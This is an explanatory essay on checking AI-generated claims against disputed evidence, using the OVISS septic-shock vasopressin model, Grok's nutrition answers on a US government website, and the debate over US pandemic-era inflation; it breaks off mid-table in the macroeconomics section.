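To see whether the rule might save lives, Kalimouttou and colleagues checked, hour by hour, whether each doctor had done what the rule would have. After they adjusted for differences in the records, the odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high when care matched the rule as when it didn't (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40 in 100 patients would otherwise die, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.81 gives 0.54, which means 35 deaths in 100. Saving five in every hundred patients would be a very large benefit, though the rule would also give an expensive drug to almost three times as many patients.

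But doctors chose the treatments, sometimes for reasons that also affected survival and aren't in the records, so the comparison between matching and non-matching care is confounded. Suppose a patient has a bowel injury that surgeons can't repair, and the family and doctors have agreed to stop active treatment. The rule recommends vasopressin, but the doctor doesn't start it, and the patient dies. The death counts in the rule's favour, although vasopressin wouldn't have saved the patient.

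A few such patients are enough to make the rule look beneficial. Suppose 1,000 patients received care that matched the rule, and 35% of them died. Another 1,000 received care that didn't match it. Of these, 80 were beyond help and all died, as did 35% of the other 920. The second group then has 402 deaths against 350 in the first, and the odds ratio is 0.80, even though vasopressin had no effect on survival.

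These numbers are invented, and hidden reasons can also work the other way. A doctor who knows that a surgeon has just drained an abscess might hold off on vasopressin because the patient is about to improve. That patient's recovery then counts against the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that their data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors got it under control. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a critique that uses OVISS as its worked example, adds antibiotic choice and bacterial culture results to the missing information.

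Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain their result. Their E-value, the usual measure of this, was 1.46. The calculation first converts the odds ratio into a risk ratio. When deaths are common, statisticians often approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, which here is 0.9. If R is the reciprocal, 1.11, the E-value is R + √(R(R − 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46. A hidden factor that made both a mismatch and death 46% more likely could therefore account for the whole association. The same calculation for 0.91, the weaker end of the odds ratio's confidence interval, gives 1.27, so a factor that made both 27% more likely could make the result statistically insignificant. Murray and colleagues conclude that fairly small unrecorded differences could matter.

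The study also included tests that should find no effect. For example, following the rule shouldn't affect whether a patient dies in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour, and the data showed no significant link. This gives some reassurance about the method, but the test can't detect the problem in the bowel example, because a patient who was beyond help would be equally likely to die in an odd or even hour.

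Following a different rule has also been associated with lower mortality. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) looked at 155 patients in a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 and withhold it below that. Of the patients whose doctors followed the protocol, 30.6% died, compared with 52.6% of the others. The OVISS rule would often break this protocol, since it typically starts vasopressin at 0.20. But in two-thirds of the cases that broke the protocol, doctors had withheld vasopressin at a high norepinephrine dose, and the OVISS rule would probably have called for vasopressin in most of those cases too. De Nadal warns that the data can't establish a cause, and almost any sensible protocol could show a similar association if doctors abandon protocols when a case is going badly.

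*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* applied another statistical method to two of the three outside databases that OVISS had used and got a different result. Adding vasopressin early made no significant difference to mortality in either database.

### Scoring a rule that nobody followed

Kalimouttou and colleagues also estimated how many points patients would have earned if doctors had always followed the rule. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, which means judging one way of making decisions using records of decisions made another way.

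Very few patients' treatment happens to follow the rule from start to finish, so it is hard to evaluate the rule using only those patients. If doctors agree with a rule 70% of the time at each of ten decisions, and the decisions are independent, treatment fully matches the rule for 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of patients. In OVISS, 2,362 patients received vasopressin and would also have received it under the rule. Doctors started it in the hour the rule recommended for only 338 of them, or 14%.

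Weighted importance sampling makes these few patients stand in for the rest. Each one gets a weight w, which is 1 divided by the estimated probability that doctors would have made that whole series of decisions. If G is the number of points a patient earned, the estimate for the rule is a weighted average,

(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

Patients whose doctors departed from the rule at any point get a weight of zero. A patient whose doctors matched the rule at all ten decisions, with a 70% chance of doing so each time, gets a weight of about 35. If the chance was only 30% each time, the weight is about 169,000, so that patient counts as much as nearly 4,800 patients with a weight of 35. Whether the rule looks excellent or terrible then depends on whether that one patient lives.

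More often there is no such patient, so the estimate includes nobody from the cases where doctors and the rule disagree most. The Bottom Line makes this criticism of OVISS. Doctors probably vary most in difficult cases, so the method tests the rule mainly on easy ones. The weights also depend on a model of what doctors would do, and Kalimouttou and colleagues don't report how accurate theirs was.

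Patients would earn an estimated 31 more points under the rule, with a confidence interval from 15 to 52. For the 628 test patients from California alone, the interval ran from −48 to 129. Data from more patients would narrow these intervals but wouldn't supply the reasons missing from the records.

The points are open to dispute. The Bottom Line notes that, counting only the points for death and survival, a patient who goes to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours. Murray and colleagues would like a version in which the small rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death.

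The results also changed with the settings. With the multiplier of 0.99 in the value formula, a point earned 24 hours from now is worth 79% of a point earned now. With 0.95, it is worth 29%. When Kalimouttou and colleagues switched to 0.95, the odds ratio for death rose from 0.81 to 0.91 and lost statistical significance. The benefit also lost significance when they used two-hour steps or weighted each part of the score equally. Poorly chosen settings could make a real benefit look weaker in this way, but no one can determine from the records which settings are right.

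The same difficulties arose with an earlier model, the AI Clinician, which another team published in 2018. It chose doses of intravenous fluids and vessel-narrowing drugs for patients with sepsis. Like OVISS, it learned from old records, and its creators concluded that its choices were better on average than doctors'. Part of their evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the model would have chosen. But doctors and the model may have agreed most often about patients who were likely to survive anyway.

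### How many patients a trial needs

Specialists mostly treated OVISS as an idea worth testing. Murray and colleagues praised the use of several outside datasets, but thought the apparent benefit was larger than they would expect from earlier trials. They also pointed out that the three simple rules OVISS was compared with all start vasopressin later than current evidence supports, which made them easy to outperform. The Bottom Line was broadly enthusiastic about a bedside trial in which a person would check that the model's decisions weren't dangerous.

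A randomised trial avoids the problem of doctors' hidden reasons, but it needs a lot of patients. Suppose 30% of patients die under usual care and 27% would die under the rule. With n patients in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73) / n) = √(0.4071 / n).

By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in all. Setting 0.03 equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

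n = 2.8² × 0.4071 / 0.03² ≈ 3,550.

The trial would therefore need about 7,100 patients in total. Smaller benefits need far larger trials.

| Fall in mortality | Patients in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | 290 |
| 30% to 25.8% (an odds ratio of 0.81) | 1,800 |
| 30% to 27% | 3,550 |
| 30% to 29% | 32,600 |

### Trials of vasopressin

The earlier trials were much smaller. In VASST (Russell 2008), 778 patients received either vasopressin or more norepinephrine. After 28 days, 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group had died. The difference of 3.9 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 points in vasopressin's favour to 3 points against it. Among patients with less severe shock, 26.5% died with vasopressin and 35.7% without, which encouraged some specialists to think the drug works best early. The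 OVISS rule therefore matched what some experts already suspected.

In the VANISH trial, published in 2016, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* links this early start to less need for dialysis. But *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* notes that neither VASST nor VANISH showed a fall in overall mortality. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, in which the risk of death with the drug was 0.95 times the risk without it (interval 0.87 to 1.04). The corresponding figure in OVISS would be about 0.86 if 30% of patients otherwise died.

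Those trials compared vasopressin with other treatment. The first large trial of when to start it, VASSPR, finished after OVISS came out. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The standing advice in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4. Each hospital began with one of the two doses, chosen at random, and switched to the other every month. Doctors could ignore the advice for any patient. The trial enrolled everyone with septic shock and took its data mainly from routine records, which allowed it to recruit thousands of patients in a year and a half.

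The results appeared in October 2026. Among 3,959 adults, there was no significant difference in survival, according to Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026). Slightly more patients in the early group developed cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly. Peltan concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) adds that the other outcomes didn't improve either. In OVISS, by contrast, the odds of needing dialysis were less than half as high when care matched the rule.

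VASSPR counts against the OVISS rule, though it didn't test the rule itself. Its two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.4, lie on either side of the rule's typical 0.20, and the higher one is close to the 0.37 at which doctors in OVISS typically started. By the formula above, a trial of this size can detect a fall in mortality of roughly four percentage points. If 33% of patients otherwise died, as Peltan and colleagues assumed, an odds ratio of 0.81 would mean a fall of 4.5 points. But they also expected about 30% of patients never to reach the lower threshold. The advice couldn't help those patients, and any doctors who ignored it made the two groups more alike. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit of two or three points.

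The rule selects patients by lactate, organ failure and time since onset as well as norepinephrine dose, so it might work where a fixed threshold doesn't. But it would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, so careful selection seems unlikely to be the main source of its benefit.

Another trial, listed in Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*, uses prompts in the hospital's software to have doctors start vasopressin at either lower or higher norepinephrine doses. It aims to enroll 300 patients, 150 in each group, which is too few to reliably detect anything smaller than a near-halving of mortality. It doesn't test the OVISS rule either.

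### When trials overturn accepted practice

Contradicting doctors' practice is not strong evidence against a rule, because trials often contradict that practice too. A 2013 review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues covered ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) found it no better than a simpler or older alternative, or worse, 138 (38%) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive. Prasad's group calls a result against an established practice a medical reversal. In 2019 Diana Herrera-Perez, Prasad and others found 396 reversals among more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals.

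The 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, and editors of a leading journal may be more interested in a trial that overturns a practice than in one that confirms it. The second study's total also includes many trials of new treatments, so its 396 cases don't give a failure rate for established ones.

The reversals count against OVISS as well as in its favour, because some of the overturned practices had rested on the same kind of evidence as OVISS. Doctors once prescribed hormones after the menopause partly to protect the heart, because women who took them had fewer heart attacks. In 2002 a large randomised trial found no protection. The women who chose hormones had probably been healthier to begin with.

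### Why a diagnosis is easier to check

If an AI finds cancer in a scan that radiologists consider clear, a biopsy of that patient can check the diagnosis within days. A treatment rule can't be checked in one patient, because it is a claim about what would happen under a different decision, and doctors see only the outcome of the treatment the patient received.

Checking the model as a whole takes longer. Suppose it flags 50 scans out of 1,000, and biopsies find cancer in 30 of those patients and rule it out in the other 20. Nobody knows yet how many cancers the model missed in the remaining 950. Doctors won't biopsy all the people it didn't flag, so they have to wait and see who falls ill.

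Doctors can also check a forecast, such as a warning that a patient will go into shock within a day, by waiting to see what happens, but only if nobody acts on it. If they treat the patient and the patient stays well, the warning may have been false or the treatment may have worked. A biopsy can confirm that the AI was right about a cancer, but some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Only a trial can show whether people live longer when doctors look for the cancer.

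## Nutrition: disagreement over saturated fat and protein

In early February 2026 the US government's website RealFood.gov began inviting visitors to ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, about food. The site promotes dietary guidelines the government had published a month earlier, and some of Grok's answers contradicted them. Checking which was right takes longer than in septic shock, where researchers can count deaths after 28 days, because a diet may take decades to cause or prevent a heart attack.

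A White House official confirmed to Nextgov/FCW that this was the ordinary public version of Grok (*Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok*, 2026). After the reporters asked about it, the administration changed the words "Use Grok" to "Use AI" but kept the same link.

The *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, from the US departments of health (HHS) and agriculture (USDA), sets a goal of 1.2 to 1.6 grams of protein a day per kilogram of body weight, where the long-standing allowance is 0.8. For someone who weighs 70 kg, that means 84 to 112 grams instead of 56. In *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees*, Mullin (2026) described asking Grok for a personal figure and getting 0.8. When she added that she did strength training four days a week, the answer rose close to the new goal. Grok also recommended plants, fish, poultry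 and eggs as protein sources and advised limiting red meat, which the guidelines list among the foods to eat.

IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options* quotes an answer from Grok: "the emphasis on saturated fats and animal proteins contradicts longstanding evidence". All this evidence comes from a few journalists' questions, and other users may have got different answers.

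### Repeating older advice

Grok contradicted officials who had departed from what most nutrition scientists advise. A committee of 20 scientists had spent about two years reviewing the evidence before the administration set much of its report aside. According to CSPI, an American consumer group, the departments rejected 30 of the committee's 56 recommendations. These include replacing butter with vegetable oils and eating more beans and less red meat. They also include proposals such as market research on the names of food groups, so the count exaggerates the scientific disagreement.

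So Grok's answer was not a conclusion that most experts reject. Grok had discovered nothing, and it probably gave the older advice because that advice is common in the text that language models learn from. For the same reason, its agreement with the committee is not an independent second opinion.

The two protein figures also serve different purposes. The allowance of 0.8 grams per kilogram is the minimum that prevents deficiency in people who do little exercise. By the departments' figures, which Mullin quotes, American adults already eat about 1 gram per kilogram on average, and deficiency is rare. Nutritionists told Mullin that the higher goal suits people who exercise regularly. Neither figure shows whether everyone else would be healthier eating more protein, which is still in dispute.

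### The case for the guidelines and against them

Even severe critics like parts of the guidelines. Marion Nestle of New York University supports the advice to eat "real food" and limit ultra-processed products. In her blog post *PCRM sues government to cancel the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines*, Nestle (2026) also sides with the departments against the committee on one trial. Volunteers lived on a closed ward where researchers controlled their food, and they ate about 500 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet. The committee left this trial out because it was too short and too small. Nestle thinks the committee should have made an exception, since few people will agree to live on a locked ward for more than a few weeks.

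The departments' general case, set out in HHS and USDA's *The Scientific Foundation For The Dietary Guidelines For Americans, 2025–2030*, is that earlier guidelines relied too much on observational studies, which follow people who choose their own diets. This objection is reasonable, because people who follow official advice also tend to look after themselves in other ways, and this confounding is hard to remove. Even Palacios (2026), a member of the sidelined committee, calls much of the research on saturated fat "unsettled and controversial" in *How the new protein and dairy diet*. Palacios objects mainly that the new reviewers worked without a public protocol, so nobody outside could tell whether they had picked the evidence they preferred.

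CSPI's most telling criticism is about the burden of proof. The departments presume that minimally processed foods are healthy and demand strong causal evidence before recommending anything more processed. Under that rule, they can recommend butter without further evidence but would need a large trial to recommend a refined vegetable oil. Someone who presumed that the older advice was right could read the same studies and reach the opposite conclusion. The departments also acknowledge that most of their evidence against highly processed foods is observational.

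Each side accuses the other of bias. CSPI found that seven of the nine scientific reviewers had ties to companies or trade groups that stood to gain. The departments had published most of these ties. Zimmerman (2026) reported in *Trump admin’s dietary guidelines face lawsuit from doctors’ group* that the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine had sued over the influence of the beef and dairy industries. The committee promotes plant-based diets, so it isn't neutral either.

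The guidelines are very hard to follow as written, and this criticism takes only a minute to check. They keep the old limit on saturated fat of 10% of calories, or about 22 grams in a 2,000-calorie diet, but also recommend three daily servings of dairy, preferably full-fat. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's article *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030* adds up the saturated fat in a cup of whole milk (5 grams), some full-fat Greek yogurt (6) and an ounce of cheddar (6). These total 17 grams, and a tablespoon of butter brings the total to 24, before any meat. The sum doesn't show whether the guidelines are wrong about the limit or about full-fat dairy and butter.

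### The Women's Health Initiative

The obvious way to find out is a large randomised trial, and the Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, ran one in the 1990s. Researchers randomly assigned 48,835 women aged 50 to 79, 40% to a low-fat diet with regular group sessions and 60% to their usual diet. The low-fat group was supposed to get only 20% of its calories from fat and to eat more fruit, vegetables and grains.

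After about eight years, the rate of coronary heart disease in the low-fat group was 0.97 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.06). The ratio for breast cancer was 0.91 (0.83 to 1.01). Neither difference was statistically significant.

This doesn't show that fat is harmless, because the two groups' diets were never as different as the researchers had planned. The low-fat group reported getting 24% of its calories from fat after one year and 29% by the sixth year, when the other group's figure was 37%. Its share of calories from saturated fat was only 2.9 percentage points lower. The women in the low-fat group had also cut down on unsaturated fats, which, under the older advice, should replace saturated ones.

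Even these figures depend on what the women wrote on questionnaires. Researchers measured how much energy a sample of 544 women used and found that the low-fat group had under-reported its calories by 32% and the comparison group by 27%. Women who had spent years hearing about healthy eating may have been more inclined to leave foods out, which would make the diets look more different than they were.

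Some effects may also have taken longer to appear. After almost 20 years, deaths from breast cancer were 21% lower in the low-fat group. The researchers had examined many outcomes by then, so this could be a chance finding. Few people would want to repeat a 20-year trial to check.

### PREDIMED

A Spanish trial, PREDIMED, got a much clearer result by adding foods rather than removing them. It enrolled 7,447 people at high risk of heart disease. One group received free olive oil and advice on a Mediterranean diet, another received free nuts and the same advice, and a control group received advice to eat less fat. In the results published in 2013, both Mediterranean groups had about 8 heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 people a year, compared with 11 in the control group.

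In 2017 the British anaesthetist John Carlisle published a statistical check of more than 5,000 trials. He compared the ages, weights and other characteristics of each trial's groups at the start, looking for differences too large or too small to be due to chance. PREDIMED was among the trials that looked odd. Its investigators rechecked their records and found that 425 people had simply received the same diet as someone else in their household. At one site, a researcher had assigned whole clinics rather than individual patients. If a clinic in a poor district gets the control diet, the effects of poverty can be mistaken for effects of the diet.

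The journal retracted the paper in 2018 and published a new version the same day. The rate of cardiovascular events was 0.69 times the control group's in the olive oil group (0.53 to 0.91) and 0.72 times in the nuts group (0.54 to 0.95). Excluding 1,588 people whose group assignment was doubtful made little difference. Even so, the investigators no longer stated outright that the diet had prevented the events.

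Carlisle's check took few resources and no access to patients, and it found a real fault. It couldn't have found a fault that left the groups looking normal. PREDIMED found no clear difference in deaths from all causes, and it didn't compare butter with oil. It is decent evidence for olive oil and nuts as part of a particular diet, but it provides little evidence about the steak and whole milk in the new guidelines.

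### One set of data, 1,200 analyses

Observational studies are much cheaper than trials, but researchers have to decide how to analyse them. Suppose heavier people eat more red meat and also die younger. If meat made them heavier, adjusting for weight hides part of the harm. If they were heavier for other reasons, not adjusting makes meat look more harmful than it is. Both choices are defensible, and researchers often can't tell from the data alone which is right.

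In 2024 Wang, Zeraatkar and colleagues measured how much such choices matter, in a study that the cardiologist John Mandrola describes in The Hospitalist. They started from 15 published studies of unprocessed red meat and early death, which had used 70 different methods between them. The published hazard ratios, which compare death rates at higher and lower meat consumption, ranged from 0.63 to 2.31.

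Combining the choices in those 70 methods gave about 10 quadrillion possible analyses. Just 53 yes-or-no decisions produce nine quadrillion combinations. The researchers cut the number to about 1,400 by drawing 20 random sets of factors to adjust for. They ran these analyses on a single American health survey from 2007 to 2014 and dropped some 200 whose results were too imprecise.

| | Result of about 1,200 analyses |
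|---|---|
| Lowest and highest hazard ratio | 0.51 and 1.75 |
| Median hazard ratio | 0.94 |
| Analyses with a ratio above 1 | 36% |
| Statistically significant, meat associated with fewer deaths | 40 |
| Statistically significant, meat associated with more deaths | 8 |

A researcher using peer-reviewed methods could have reported that meat-eaters died at half the rate of others, or at almost twice the rate. This helps explain how honest experts can disagree for decades.

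The study is weaker evidence that red meat is harmless. Zeraatkar told Mandrola that 4% of the analyses were significant, about what one would expect if meat had no effect. But all 1,200 analyses used the same people. If the meat-eaters in this survey were unusually healthy, most of the analyses would share the same error, and none could adjust for a factor that the survey didn't record. The median also gives poor methods the same weight as good ones. An AI could usefully run a million analyses in an afternoon and report the whole range of results, but somebody would still have to argue about which analyses to believe.

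### Where the evidence on LDL agrees

Nutrition scientists have a good reply to the criticism that their field can't establish anything, and their best example is LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls. Frank Sacks of Harvard told CSPI that the case against saturated fat is consistent across randomised trials, observational studies and animal studies. These three kinds of evidence are especially useful together because they have different weaknesses.

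In a feeding trial, researchers provide the meals for a few weeks, so they know much more accurately what people ate. Ronald Mensink pooled such trials for the World Health Organization in 2016. Moving 1% of calories from saturated to polyunsaturated fat lowered LDL by about 0.055 mmol/L. Moving them to monounsaturated fat lowered it by 0.042, and moving them to carbohydrate lowered it by 0.033.

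Genes come close to providing a lifelong randomised trial, because chance decides which variants a child inherits and later income doesn't affect them. In a study of 9,524 white Americans, about 3% had a variant that lowered LDL by 15%, and these people had 47% less coronary heart disease than the rest. A pooled analysis of 26 statin trials, with about 170,000 people, found that each 1 mmol/L fall in LDL cut major events such as heart attacks and strokes by 22%.

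Together these results allow a rough prediction. If someone replaces saturated fat that supplies 5% of their total calories, about the amount in a tablespoon and a half of butter, with polyunsaturated fat, their LDL should fall by 5 × 0.055 = 0.275 mmol/L. The expected rate of events is then 0.78^0.275 = 0.93 times what it was, a fall of 7%.

| Replacement for the saturated fat | Fall in LDL (mmol/L) | Predicted fall in events |
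|---|---|---|
| Polyunsaturated fat, as in sunflower oil | 0.28 | 7% |
| Monounsaturated fat, as in olive oil | 0.21 | 5% |
| Carbohydrate | 0.17 | 4% |

The prediction assumes that a diet works like a statin taken for about five years. Having lower LDL from birth seems to protect people more, so lifelong habits may matter more than the table suggests. The prediction also treats all carbohydrates alike, though lentils and white bread probably affect health differently.

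The same calculation explains the disappointing result of the Women's Health Initiative. LDL fell by only about 0.09 mmol/L more in the low-fat group than in the comparison group, which predicts 2% fewer events. The low-fat group had 3% less heart disease, with a confidence interval that included no effect. The difference in LDL was too small to test the theory about LDL properly, so the result doesn't refute it.

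### Lower cholesterol and longer lives

A feeding trial can show within weeks that oil lowers LDL more than butter does, but not that people who switch to oil live longer. HHS and USDA emphasize this distinction, and they are right that drugs which lower LDL have had mixed results. Torcetrapib, for example, lowered LDL by about a quarter, but in a trial of 15,000 people that ended in 2006, deaths rose by more than half. The drug also raised blood pressure. Anything that changes LDL may change something else, and a food contains far more substances than a pill.

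The American College of Cardiology's *How Do the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines For Americans Measure Up* (2026) notes that cheese raises LDL compared with unsaturated fats, yet studies have not associated dairy foods with more heart disease. Dairy fat may have different effects in cheese than in butter, or people who eat a lot of cheese may be healthier for other reasons. The same review finds higher LDL and more deaths with butter than with plant oils, although the evidence on deaths is observational.

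Opponents of the 10% limit prefer to cite old trials. The MAHA Report, a newsletter that supports the health secretary's movement, cites a group of them from the 1960s and 1970s with 67,000 participants. The trial hardest to reconcile with the older advice is the Minnesota Coronary Experiment, which replaced saturated fat with corn oil in the meals of more than 9,000 people in hospitals and a nursing home. Cholesterol fell by 14%, but deaths did not. But only about a quarter of the participants ate the diet for a year or more, and the margarine used may have contained trans fats, which harm the heart. Christopher Ramsden, who led the 2016 reanalysis of the trial, also compiled the data for the departments' scientific report.

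Pooling trials helps only a little. A 2020 Cochrane review found that cutting saturated fat for at least two years reduced cardiovascular events by 17% (confidence interval 2% to 30%). The risk of death was 4% lower, but the interval ran from 10% lower to 3% higher. So there is fairly good evidence that replacing saturated fat with unsaturated fat prevents some heart attacks, but trials haven't clearly shown that it lengthens life. Grok's answers were closer to this evidence than the guidelines' advice on butter and beef tallow, though this applies only to fat.

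### Confirming a new claim about diet

Suppose an AI made a new claim, such as that the fat in cheese is harmless even though it raises LDL. Researchers would first need a precise version, because "cheese is harmless" can't be tested until someone specifies how much cheese, what it replaces, who eats it and which diseases the claim covers. They could then publish their methods in advance and test the claim on observational data the AI had never seen, using many analyses rather than one. Feeding trials could test any mechanism the AI proposed. If the AI correctly predicted the results of several unpublished feeding trials, that would be a reason to take the AI seriously, though only about blood markers.

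Confirming an effect on disease would still require a randomised trial that counted heart attacks and deaths. HHS and USDA's *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* (2026) calls in its appendices for long trials with outcomes chosen in advance, though for testing food additives. If 5% of people would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke within five years, a trial would need about 66,000 people in each group, all keeping to their diets, to detect an effect as small as the 7% in the table.

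Some dietary claims are much easier to test, and an AI that wanted to win an argument about food would do well to start with one of them. In rural China, researchers gave people in 300 villages a salt substitute in which potassium chloride replaced a quarter of the sodium chloride, while people in another 300 villages kept using ordinary salt. The trial had 20,995 participants, most of whom had already had a stroke. After about five years, the stroke rate was 14% lower and the death rate 12% lower in the villages given the substitute. Participants didn't have to count calories or give up any foods, and the researchers could confirm the change in diet from urine samples.

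## Macroeconomics: disagreement over inflation and government spending

Researchers tested salt in a randomised trial in Chinese villages, but nobody can test national budgets that way. In macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, no AI system seems to have reached a conclusion that most economists reject. But economists' own sharp dispute over American inflation from 2021 to 2023 shows how hard such a conclusion would be to check. They now know which forecasts were right, but they still disagree about what caused the inflation.

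### Would inflation pass by itself?

Between March 2020 and March 2021, the US government approved about $5 trillion of pandemic relief. *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2023) describes the argument that followed. Optimists such as David Reifschneider and David Wilcox thought a large burst of inflation was unlikely, because inflation had barely responded to low unemployment in recent decades and people expected inflation to stay low. Critics, including the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers and Blanchard himself, warned that so much spending would cause a shortage of workers, which would push up wages and then prices.

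The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, agreed with the optimists. In June 2021 it still expected inflation to return close to its 2% target by 2023. The table, based on figures from *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026), shows how forecasts of 2021 inflation changed during that year.

| | First forecast in 2021 | Last forecast in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Chip survey of forecasters | 2.0% (January) | 4.6% (December) |
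| Congressional Budget Office | 1.9% (February) | 3.4% (July) |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 2.5% (February) | 4.6% (November) |
| Federal Reserve | 2.4% (March) | 5.3% (December) |

Inflation averaged 6.9%. The Fed forecasts a different price index, which usually rises a little more slowly, but that difference explains only a small part of its error. The critics were right that inflation would be high, but it was higher than they had expected.

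Older people did better than most professionals. In February 2021, Americans over 60, who had lived through the inflation of the 1970s, typically expected 4% over the next year, while those under 40 expected 3%. Stevanović also corrected a simple statistical model's forecasts by the amount it had missed by in 1978 and 1979, which gave 6.8%, almost exactly right. He argues that forecasters could have chosen this comparison at the time because supply chains were already under severe strain. But it is much easier to pick the right decade afterwards, and some economists also predicted high inflation after the 2008 financial crisis that did not occur.

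### Did it take high unemployment to bring inflation down?

By June 2022 prices were 9.1% higher than a year earlier, and the debate had moved on to how to slow inflation. Summers said in London that containing it would take five years of 6% unemployment, two years of 7.5% or one year of 10%, as Mellor (2022) reported in *5 years at 6% unemployment or 1 year at 10%*. The Fed was much more optimistic. It expected inflation to fall below 3% in 2023 and close to 2% in 2024, with unemployment reaching only 4.1%, according to Anstey (2022) in *Larry Summers says unemployment may have to skyrocket toward 6%*.

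A year later inflation was 3.0%, and unemployment was 3.6%, the same as in June 2022. Summers had been right about the danger of inflation in 2021 but wrong about how much ending it would hurt the economy. A defender could point out that inflation was still around 3% in March 2026, so perhaps it has not been fully contained. But the deep slump Summers had described did not happen.

Part of this dispute was about job vacancies. Summers, Blanchard and Alex Domash thought employers were unlikely to cut vacancies much without unemployment rising, while Andrew Figura and Christopher Waller of the Fed thought they could. In June 2023 Bernanke and Blanchard still couldn't say which side was right. They estimated that the lowest unemployment rate compatible with stable inflation was 3.6% if employers were again filling jobs as easily as before the pandemic, and 4.3% if they weren't.

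The fall in inflation doesn't prove what had caused it to rise. The Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz (2023) took the fall as proof that supply disruptions and shifts in demand had caused most of the inflation, and that it had been "transitory". But the Fed had raised its interest rate from near zero to over 5%, so someone who blamed excessive spending would also have expected inflation to fall. The claim that inflation was "transitory" is also hard to check unless someone says how long that means. Inflation did pass, but later than the Fed had predicted in 2021.

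### Two explanations of the same inflation

Bernanke and Blanchard used a model of wages, prices and expected inflation to estimate how much each source contributed to the inflation. They found that shortages, especially of cars, were the main source in the second quarter of 2021. Energy prices accounted for much of the rise from late 2021 to mid-2022. The critics' forecast had been right, but largely for the wrong reason. The shortage of workers, which had worried them most, contributed little at first and was still a minor source in early 2023, though its share was growing.

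The model's equations for wages and expectations are better supported than its equation for prices. The first two used only data from before the pandemic, and they still predicted what happened during it fairly well. The price equation used data from the pandemic itself, so its close fit is less impressive. For that equation, Bernanke and Blanchard measured shortages by how often Americans searched Google for "shortage", which they chose over several other measures because it explained the most.

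Ten central banks then applied the model to their own economies, and Bernanke and Blanchard (2024) summarised the results. According to Axios' *Top economists give clues on what's next for global inflation* (2024), tight labour markets had almost no role in starting the inflation in any of these economies. This agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent studies would be, since any flaw in the model would affect all ten results.

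Giannone and Primiceri (2024), in *The Drivers of Post-Pandemic Inflation*, concluded instead that demand caused more than half of the rise and fall in American inflation. They used data from 1997 to 2019 to predict output and prices, then compared their predictions with the actual figures. Higher demand tends to raise both output and prices, while lower supply raises prices but reduces output. They used these patterns to estimate how much of each difference came from demand.

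The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Bernanke and Blanchard take energy and food prices as given, while Giannone and Primiceri ask what moved them. Both pairs agree that strong demand raised commodity prices. Suppose inflation is 5 points above normal, with 3 points from petrol, 1.5 from cars and 0.5 from wages. If a sudden rise in spending caused 2 of the petrol points, 1 of the car points and all of the wage effect, then petrol was the largest single source of the extra inflation, and demand still caused 3.5 of the 5 points.

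They also use the word "demand" differently. If a shortage of computer chips raises car prices and the Fed tolerates more of the resulting inflation than it would have before 2020, Giannone and Primiceri attribute the extra inflation to demand. The definition is reasonable, but other economists might still call that inflation a supply problem. Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers chose to analyse the data, as with red meat and early death.

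The argument continues. Lansing (2025), in *Demand versus Supply*, revised in June 2026, also finds that demand dominated. But even agreement on the cause wouldn't settle what central banks should have done. Giannone and Primiceri think demand drove inflation in the euro area too, yet they estimate that holding inflation near 2% would have left economic activity there 5% lower in 2024.

### Why a working heater can look useless

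Explanations are hard to check partly because governments and central banks react to the economy they are trying to influence. Capital Gains' *Why Macro Policy is Such a Bad Predictor of Macro Data* credits Milton Friedman with comparing them to a thermostat. Suppose each litre of fuel warms a house by 2 °C, and a thermostat keeps the house at 20 °C.

| Outside | Fuel burned | Inside |
|---|---|---|
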